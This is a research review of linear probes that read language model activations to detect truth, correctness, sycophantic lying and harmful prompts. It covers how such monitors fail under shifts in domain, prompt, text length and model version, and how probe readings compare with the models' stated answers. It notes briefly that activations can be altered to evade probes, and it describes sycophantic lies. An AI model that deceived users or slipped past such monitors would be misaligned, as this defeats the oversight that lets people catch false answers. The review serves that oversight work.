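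In one version of the sycophancy data, the researchers kept only questions that the model had at first answered correctly. Every lie was then also a false answer, which a truth detector should have caught, yet the probes did about as badly as before. The format had also changed, since the answers were option letters rather than full statements. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that tracks literal truth should rank the statements exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0, and one that tracks honesty towards the user should reach 1, so the result of 0.55 fits neither. Probes fitted on the inverted data and tested on the ordinary statements scored about 0.28, so they had partly learned literal truth with its sign reversed.

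Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset alone. They conclude that some directions work across all these domains, and that a probe fitted on one domain can miss them.

### Comparing the directions of two probes

Researchers often compare probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) found that the vectors of probes for different tasks were almost at right angles, which suggests that each task has its own truth direction.

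Ying and colleagues argue that the plain cosine is misleading because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Their activations have 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation lies in fewer than 100 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still give nearly the same answers. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together:

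cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)).

Suppose each activation has two independent components, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their plain cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which makes the probes look nearly opposite, but their cosine weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83.

Across pairs of datasets, a linear fit on the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in the AUROC of transferred probes (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the plain cosine. For example, probes fitted on definitional truths reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, although the plain cosine between the two directions was close to zero.

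Ying and colleagues leave a full theoretical explanation to future work, but part of it follows from the formula. A probe's score is w·h + b, so w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and the weighted cosine is their correlation. If probe B, which was fitted on the test domain, ranks the statements almost perfectly, then a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must rank them well too. The formula explains well why transfer succeeds or fails, but it's less useful for predicting failure in advance, because fitting probe B requires labels from the new domain, and a researcher who has those labels could test the old probe directly.

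### Chat training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods

In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which were trained only to predict text, probes fitted on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, which were further trained to hold conversations, they reached 0.62 and 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other kinds of falsehood inside the model, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

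This result is unwelcome because researchers most want to use probes on chat models. It depends partly on how the probes are fitted. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared only with a stronger penalty on large weights. Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for dependable detection.

### Layers and tasks

A probe reads one layer, and fitting it at a different layer can change which feature it finds. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Probes fitted on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar new sentences from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences, the probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, as in the worked negation example. By the middle layers, these probes handled negations well.

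Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along each of the two directions Bürger and colleagues had described. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the other. The two-dimensional structure therefore looks like a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

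Reading a later layer seems to be an easy remedy, but the tests covered only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In Garg's comparison, the probe on a 70-billion-parameter model still got most negated city sentences wrong at the layer Marks and Tegmark had selected.

Failures were more lasting on tasks that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe fitted on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82 at layer 25, but one fitted on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. With two cities, a model can check two separate facts without counting. Performance began to break down with lists of three.

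Arithmetic showed the same pattern. Probes fitted on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on simple sentences about cities, but they did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on equations with three. Probes fitted on equations with two operations still scored below 0.65 on those with three.

A probe's failure on a hard task can have more than one cause. When Poulis and colleagues put a question about correctness before the equation, even a probe fitted on three-operation equations reached only 0.59. The model may not have worked out the answer by that point, or may have encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with what the models could answer, so the experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. For the counting task, the 0.82 shows that some usable information was present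 and that the transferred probe missed it.

### Instructions and prompt templates

Most truth probes read activations from a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement. For simple facts, the resulting probe directions were almost at right angles to the original ones, and probes fitted on bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers when the question was added. The question also improved transfer from two-operation arithmetic to simple facts, which was weak without it but reached 0.96 with it. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions, so the main change came from asking the model to judge a statement rather than just read it.

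*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied prompt wording in more detail, for a different concept: whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Some researchers measure this with a probe made by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and tested all 36 pairings, keeping the task texts identical.

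Two directions computed from the same pair of prompts on separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68°. Using more tasks therefore makes a direction look very stable without making it less dependent on the prompts.

The plain cosine can exaggerate such differences, as the last example with two probes showed, but here the conclusions changed too. When Noël changed only the prompt describing ordinary use, the correlation between model size and score across four Qwen2.5 models ranged from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and Noël's design could reproduce both results. The reliability of comparisons between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would rise only to 0.021 with unlimited tasks but to 0.541 with unlimited prompts.

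Noël did not test truth directions, although a difference-of-means truth probe uses the same calculation. Truth may be more stable, because a city's location does not depend on how a researcher phrases the instruction, whereas "a prompt that announces a test" can mean different things. The results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that truth probes are not fully stable either.

### Surface wording, medical specialty and corpus

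Findings differ somewhat on how well truth probes tolerate new wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the surface form of true and false statements and concluded that probes depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* found probes more robust to changes of style.

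The medical study separated several changes that usually occur together. It paired each of 500 US medical exam questions with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. The researchers fitted probes on the textbook versions in four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, where the average AUROC on new questions was 0.775.

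| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Corpus: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Corpus: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The style result is fairly strong evidence because the rewriting was drastic. A language model scored the clinical notes and casual versions as six to seven times more surprising than the original questions. Clinical notes, with their fragments and abbreviations, were the hardest style for all four models. Fitting the probes on a mixture of styles recovered 0.06 on average, so part of the loss came from narrow training data.

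MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, was a more serious problem, with the AUROC falling to between 0.52 and 0.60. Its questions are shorter and plainer than those in the US exam, but rewriting 100 of them in the US format barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after). The changes in specialty and style, even combined, are too small to explain the drop. The researchers suspect the cause is how the exam writers word wrong answers, but they inferred this by elimination and did not test it.

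Similarity to the training text is evidently a poor predictor of how well a probe transfers. Real questions from an online medical forum looked less like the US exam than MedMCQA did, yet the probes reached 0.70 on them with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.68 with Llama 3 8B. With the two smaller models, they reached only 0.61 and 0.54.

Thresholds were less stable than rankings. For one model, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style.

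### Answers that a model writes itself

Exam answers and statements about cities come from people or from templates. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* argues that such synthetic data limit how well the findings carry over to text a model generates itself. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested more than 2,000 probes on model-generated text, where the probes predict whether a model's answer is correct.

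Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, shows how much the quality of the answers improves after removing those the probe rates least likely to be correct. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with the type of neural-network probe that Azaria and Mitchell introduced. Every row uses the same amount of training data.

| Data used for fitting | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
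|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| A mixture of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The choice of layer and tokens matters much more after the shift than before it. In a smaller comparison, with results averaged over two models, reading only the last token of an answer worked about as well as averaging over the whole answer on familiar data (0.57 versus 0.58), but much worse after a change of task (0.09 versus 0.25). A developer who tested only on familiar data would have no reason to prefer averaging.

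Stacey and colleagues also fitted new linear probes on each dataset separately, and these probes still worked. The activations therefore contained information about correctness in every dataset, but how that information related to the rest of the activation had changed.

Some of the loss on long answers may come from the labels. The scores in the table rely on an automatic measure of each answer's factual consistency with a reference. When a language model graded the same answers instead, the middle-layer probe's score on long answers rose from 0.12 to 0.14 after a change to several datasets from a different task, and from 0.03 to 0.14 with a mixture of other datasets. Both scores were still far below the 0.33 it reached on familiar data.

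### Length of text

A probe that averages its score over all tokens can fail simply because a text is long. Suppose a 200-token request for help with a cyberattack scores 4 per token, ordinary code scores −1, and the threshold is zero. The request alone scores 4. Surrounded by 800 tokens of code, it scores

(200 × 4 − 800 × 1) / 1,000 = 0,

and with any more code the probe returns "No".

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how large this effect can be. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 13.7% of short attack prompts and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better when trained only on short prompts, missing 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones.

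Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's misses on long attacks to 1.3%, but training took 22 times as much compute. The developers found a solution that needed less compute by redesigning the probe. One version computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Trained only on short prompts, it missed 3.0% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Taking a maximum is not enough by itself, because a long harmless prompt has many chances to score high. A linear probe that kept the maximum of a running average missed 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

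These probes detect misuse rather than truth, but a truth probe that averages over a long answer could miss a single false sentence in the same way.

### Programs and programming languages

Code is useful for testing transfer because whether a program passes its tests is an unusually clear label, and the same problem can be solved in several languages. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested probes on programs that a model had written and then judged. One probe predicted whether the program was correct, and another predicted whether the model had judged it correctly. The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

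| Change | Program correct: before → after | Verdict right: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New programming language | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.76 → 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.84 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.48 |
| BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.52 |

LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. BigCodeBench is harder for every method, and even a probe fitted on it reaches only 0.69, so the drop from 0.84 to 0.66 is less serious than it looks. But the probe for the model's verdict loses nearly all its value when the benchmark changes.

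A probe can also get a good AUROC in a transfer test by recognising hard problems. It will then rank programs for easy problems above programs for hard ones and be right most of the time, even if it can't distinguish good from bad attempts at the same problem. Campos and colleagues checked this by comparing programs only within the same problem. After a change of language, the AUROC for program correctness was 0.58 to 0.64 across all the methods and both models they tested, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled the problems.

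When the probe used only six dimensions that appear to control the model's verdict, its AUROC for Qwen3-Coder's verdict fell only from 0.76 to 0.73 after the language changed. The restriction gave no such advantage on a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

### From a base model to its successors

Developers regularly replace their models, and fitting a new probe each time takes work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether an old probe can be reused. He fitted probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

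The direction from safe to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between the two classes. This was more than the 82% to 86% predicted by a simple geometric model, in which a rotation of angle θ leaves a fraction cos θ of the separation. The difference may arise because a linear probe is unaffected by changes at right angles to its weight vector.

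The probes' performance dropped more on new data than on a new model. The base-model probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on the original collection of prompts and 0.67 to 0.84 on a second collection. Thresholds transferred even less well. A threshold that caught 90% of harmful prompts in the first collection caught 19% to 34% in the second.

We can't yet conclude that truth probes survive further training equally well. Tsatsos kept the concept fixed, and Ying and colleagues' results on sycophancy suggest that chat training may preserve one concept while reorganising another.

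### Is there a general truth direction?

There are two possible explanations for why probes fail on unfamiliar statements. One is that models have no general truth direction, only separate features for different tasks. The other is that a general direction exists, but narrow training data lead the probe to a different one. Failed transfer alone isn't enough to tell which is right. In the worked negation example, a perfect direction existed, but a probe fitted on affirmative sentences missed it.

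Success after joint training doesn't settle whether domains share a representation of truth either. Suppose each of two domains stores truth in its own coordinate, so that a statement with truth value t = ±1 has activation (t, 0) in one domain and (0, t) in the other. The domains share no truth coordinate, yet the probe (1, 1) classifies both perfectly. A model with thousands of dimensions has room for many such combinations, so a probe that works on every domain in its training data may just be a sum of specialised probes. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

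A domain left out of the fitting data gives a better test. Let each domain store 3t in its own number, and consider two cases, one where all domains also store t in a shared number and one where they do not. A difference-of-means probe fitted on n domains then points along 3/n in each familiar domain's own number and, if there is a shared number, along 1 in that. The scores for a true statement are:

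| Domains used for fitting | Shared number: familiar domain | Shared number: new domain | None shared: familiar domain | None shared: new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Fitting a probe on more domains helps only if there is a shared number. In that case, the new domain's score becomes larger relative to the scores for familiar domains, so noise is less likely to obscure it.

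For plain statements, the evidence clearly favours a component shared across datasets. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth in Ying and colleagues' datasets worked on the other four, and probes trained on one-operation arithmetic worked on statements about cities. Ying and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. The near-right angles between probes that Azizian and colleagues reported are weak evidence against a shared component, because probes that transfer almost perfectly can still have plain cosines close to zero.

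The case is much weaker for lies and long answers. The joint probe detected sycophantic lying only after training on examples of it, and Ying and colleagues conclude that such training is still necessary. Stacey and colleagues' main probe had almost no signal on long answers when trained on a mixture of other datasets. The shared part is either absent there or too weak to find with the data they used.

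Other experiments suggest that a model's information about truth lies along more than one direction. Ying and colleagues fitted a probe on all domains, removed the component along its direction from every activation, and fitted another. They repeated this several times and still found directions that worked across all domains. After removing these shared directions, they found others that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. In a separate test, they erased everything a linear probe could use to judge one kind of truth. Probes refitted on the other domains were still almost perfect on their own domains, but some no longer transferred to one another. These results support their proposal that models have some general directions, some specific ones and many in between, but don't establish which of them the model uses.

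The word "truth" also covers more than one concept in these experiments. The joint probe must accept "Paris is in France" as an ordinary statement but reject it when the prompt asks for dishonest statements. Literal truth is the same in both cases, so the probe must be using something closer to honesty in context. If a user wants to know whether Paris is in France, rejecting the statement is a mistake. Finding a general honesty direction would therefore be different from finding a general truth direction.

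Cheang, Chan and colleagues offer a third explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which is that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling learned associations. They argue that a model uses much the same internal process to produce a false answer from a strong but misleading association as it does to recall a correct one. A probe that detects recall would then transfer well between simple facts but fail on popular errors. Training it on more facts of the same kinds would not fix this, because truth and recall would still coincide in the new data.

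Ying and colleagues recommend fitting probes on data as varied as possible, but warn that no dataset is guaranteed to cover new kinds of deception. Developers can make claims about the shifts they have tested, such as a new medical specialty or a longer prompt, but success on those is limited evidence that a probe will work under an untested shift. People can also deliberately change a model's activations so that a probe misses what it was built to detect.

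## Comparisons between probe readings and the model's own answers

Even a probe that works on new material adds little if the model gives the same information when asked. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared models' factual assertions with probes on their internal states. It traced most mismatches to different prediction pathways, and only a few to deception. In 2024 Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported that a model may encode the correct answer to a question and still consistently generate a wrong one. To measure how often this happens, researchers need a definition of knowledge that applies to both activations and outputs.

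### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. For a scoring function S that uses information from the model, the degree of knowledge is

(number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

Knowledge in this sense is relative to the scoring function S. An external function may use only the probabilities the model gives to words, while an internal one may also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function scores clearly higher on average than every external function.

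One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. It is tricky because B58 is also a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers scored. P(True) is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when asked whether an answer is correct.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
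| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but all its scores are below 0.5. With the usual threshold, it would return "No" for both correct answers. A model can therefore count as knowing something under this definition even when a yes/no algorithm using the same scores would miss that knowledge.

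In the full study, the researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model mark them. The sampled answers did not include the reference answer for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it in those cases. They fitted a linear probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that the activations were likely to contain the information in the labels.

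The probe scored higher than all three external functions for every combination of model and question type. It beat the best of them by a relative 40% on average, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, it ranked the correct answers above all the wrong ones even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

These results are strong evidence that the probe extracts more from the model than the usual ways of asking it. They can't fully establish hidden knowledge as defined, because the definition covers every possible external function and the study tested only three. P(True) consistently did better than the other two, so a better question might narrow the gap further. The probe also had the advantage of learning from labeled answers.

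### Clues in the text of an answer

A probe can predict whether a model's answer is correct by detecting features of the answer that any reader could see. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments. They compared probes with a classifier that used ten such features, including length, format and completeness.

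For a model with 4 billion parameters, the visible features predicted correctness on unfamiliar problems with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which made their errors easy to spot. Before the model had written anything, four measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted correctness better than every probe. When the researchers used keywords to mark the answers, the probe's AUROC reached 0.856. But such labels depend partly on the visible text, so a probe can predict them without detecting correctness.

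*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect of question difficulty early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline included difficulty, activations added little to comparisons between answers to different questions. But they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, so they contain some information beyond its difficulty.

### Closing the output channel

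Villuri and colleagues next removed the clues in the answer by limiting the model's answers to YES or NO. They used 600 logic problems, built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas. Each problem appeared once with its valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not". Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe, tested on proof structures left out of its training data, reached an AUROC of 0.964.

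Most of the information had reached the model's output, even though this looks like concealed knowledge. A model chooses a word by computing a number, called a logit, for each candidate. The margin is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, and a model restricted to these two words answers YES whenever the margin is positive. Suppose the margins are 6 and 4 for two valid conclusions, and 3 and 1 for two foils. The model answers YES to all four, although both valid conclusions have higher margins than either foil. Subtracting 3.5 from each margin would make every answer correct.

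Qwen3-0.6B gave similar results. Its margins ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, but all were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Subtracting one constant, fitted on other proof structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by centering the margins near zero while largely preserving their order.

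The margin is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations, so it is itself a linear probe, with weights that come from the model's training instead of a researcher's labels. Qwen3-0.6B therefore has its own knowledge algorithm for these conclusions, with a useful direction but a bad threshold.

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to find out why a model's answers are no better than guessing:

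| Diagnosis | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated readout | High | High | A new threshold or solved examples |
| Concealed knowledge | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| Nothing detected | Low | Low | Neither of these |

Other output failures need different repairs. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, its margin AUROC fell to 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The ranking was almost exactly backwards, which no threshold can fix. The 8-billion-parameter model gave 113 answers containing neither YES nor NO. Its accuracy was 84.8% when it answered freely and 94.2% when the researchers applied a fitted threshold to its margin.

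The probe's advantage over the margin fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest. The probe was right on about 52 of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. It was also wrong on about 30 that the model got right, so its overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 95.0% compared with the model's 93.2%.

Gekhman and colleagues' measure, like AUROC, does not depend on a threshold, so a bad threshold cannot explain the gap they found. The two studies' results probably differ because of the tasks. Villuri and colleagues' prompts contain everything needed to check a conclusion, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' models have to recall obscure facts from their weights.

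### Answer-only controls and the grid task

A probe could also detect foils because they sound implausible. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and fitted a probe on the conclusions alone. This probe scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the full probe, which also had the premises. On foils that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.592, while the full probe scored 0.915. The model's activations therefore reflect whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but plausibility accounts for much of the overall score.

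In their second task, a statement's plausibility gives no clue to whether it is true. An ant starts at the center of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with a similar number of moves, so an answer-only probe can do no better than guess. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

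| Path length | Answer-only probe | Margin | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 moves | 0.500 | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4–6 moves | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On long paths, neither the margin nor the probe showed much signal, which suggests that the model had not computed the position. On short paths, the probe showed a partial signal, scoring 0.204 above chance, while the margin scored less than half of that, at 0.087 above chance. Villuri and colleagues' claim that most "hidden knowledge" is already in the output logits therefore fits their logic task better than this one. Both tasks are artificial, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters.

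*Masked by Consensus* (2026) proposes checking whether the information is specific to the model by comparing a probe on the model's own activations with one on another model's activations. It calls the first probe's advantage the premium gap. The logic experiment allows a similar comparison. Qwen3-0.6B always answers YES, so it is correct exactly when the conclusion is valid. A probe on Phi-3.5's activations predicted validity with an AUROC of 0.990, better than the probe on Qwen's own activations, so this comparison shows no sign of knowledge that only Qwen has. However, the test can miss such knowledge when both models tend to get the same questions right.

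### Analogies and unequal comparisons

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the widest reported gaps between a probe's readings and a model's own answers. The study tested whether models, given a phrase from a Latin sermon by Augustine, could pick out other phrases with a parallel structure. A small neural-network probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model achieved a mean average precision of 0.93, where 1 means that all the true parallels rank first. Prompting the same model to rate the phrases gave 0.18.

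However, ranking the phrases by their distance from the original scored 0.98, and adding the activations barely improved the score. The probe used activations from the whole sermon, where parallel phrases tend to be close together, while the prompt listed the candidates in random order to hide their positions. Because the prompted model lacked this clue, the gap between its results and the probe's is weak evidence that the model recognised rhetorical structure without being able to report it.

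On a second task, the models had to match stories that illustrate the same proverb. Probing and prompting the Llama models both gave about 0.35. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 0.82 through prompting alone, so the small Llama models' scores reflect their own limits rather than the task's.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) also reports a large gap on the task of classifying which capabilities a query requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94.0% of queries, compared with 68.0% when the model itself classified the queries after seeing four examples. The probes had learned the labeling scheme from training data, so part of the gap may come from the model's unfamiliarity with it.

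### Stated probabilities and inferred beliefs

Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no avoids a bad threshold, as long as the number reflects what the model would do in other contexts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test this using only outputs. They ask a model 16 questions about the same case, such as a patient who may have chronic kidney disease. Some questions ask how likely the disease is, and others ask for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. They then infer a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, from the answers. For each yes/no decision, their model assumes

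log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of z),

where the log-odds of p are log(p/(1 − p)). The number β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Both numbers can differ between questions, so a model can have a different threshold for a bet than for a medical test and still act on the same belief.

The study covers 500 cases in each of three areas: kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well. A single stated probability predicted them nearly as well, with over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power above chance. For example, if the inferred belief ranks 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranks 87%, they beat the 50% expected by chance by 40 and 37 points, and 37/40 is 92.5%.

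Weaker models' stated probabilities matched their behaviour less closely, and their decisions depended more on wording. These models often needed a higher degree of belief before acting when the decision was framed as a bet, even when the payoffs were equivalent. The strongest model mostly avoided this.

For capable models and decisions of this kind, asking a single question provides most of the information that a longer interview would. The model could still have hidden knowledge, because z comes entirely from outputs and cannot reflect information in the activations that never affects any of the 16 answers. A model that gave consistently false answers could also appear to have a coherent belief.

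The belief can also change while the model reasons. For two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between lines of reasoning. A probability from one run may therefore be a poor guide to what the model "believes" in another.

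### Beliefs and actions

A model may also have the relevant information and not act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate what the model believed about its position, the key and the door, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is

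(expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move),

with both values calculated under the decoded belief. Suppose the probe gives an 80% chance that the agent is at A and a 20% chance that it is at B. Moving up is worth 1 at A and 0 at B, while moving right is worth 0 at A and 1 at B. The expected values are 0.8 and 0.2, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.6.

Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the actions more consistent with the decoded beliefs. But the decoded beliefs also became vaguer. On states left out of the fitting data, the probe's accuracy at identifying the exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. A vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the probe in the example gave A and B equal chances, both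 moves would have an expected value of 0.5, so the gap would be zero even though the agent had made the same move.

The inferred values are also uncertain. They predicted the model's move 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. It is therefore hard to interpret the gap before reasoning as a failure to pursue what the model valued.

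Direct questions gave clearer examples. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and still chose to move that way. These cases did not require a probe, because the model could state the information when asked. Changes of plan usually did not follow corrected beliefs. The preferred move changed during reasoning in 682 cases, but the correctness of the model's reports about its current state changed in only 14 of them.

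### Agreement between methods

If several methods measure the same knowledge, they should mostly agree. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for judging whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. One trains a classifier on the model's activations, and another uses the probability of the model's answer. Of the other four, one asks the model for its confidence, one asks it whether its answer is right, one asks whether it needs more information, and one adds "none of the above" to the options.

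The methods often disagreed, and the classifier on activations agreed least with the rest. With Mistral 7B on a test of everyday reasoning, its result matched the answer to the question about needing more information in only 7% of cases. Agreement did not reliably improve with larger models, up to 70 billion parameters.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods return "known" at different rates. If one method returned "known" for 95% of questions and an independent method did so for 3%, they would agree on only about 8%. Zhao and colleagues found that the standard procedure for choosing thresholds sometimes picked values as extreme as 0.98 or 0.01. Replacing extreme thresholds with 0.5 made the method that asks for confidence more consistent when the answer options were reshuffled. Its consistency score rose from 0.05 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1.

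Reshuffling also affected the classifier on activations. Its consistency was 0.60 with Mistral on a test of academic knowledge, which is better than the 0.40 for answer probability but far from stable. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, which changed its answer to 31% of the questions that the classifier marked as known both times. The usual performance score did not reflect the instability. It rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.68, when averaged over several small changes to the prompt, even though the classifier was now marking different questions as unknown. None of the six methods is an established standard, so the disagreement does not show which one is wrong.

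### When a probe adds to asking

Probes are fairly clearly better than a model's stated confidence at estimating whether its answers are correct. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), linear probes were better calibrated in all three subject areas, meaning their probabilities matched the actual share of correct answers more closely. Stated confidence may partly measure something other than correctness. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

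Probes have a smaller advantage over signals that take more effort to extract from outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found an average calibration error of 0.141 for a linear probe and 0.130 for the frequency of an answer across repeated samples, although the probe did better on another measure. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence but nearly tied with majority voting at choosing the best answer. A probe may still be worth using because it can score an answer without repeated sampling.

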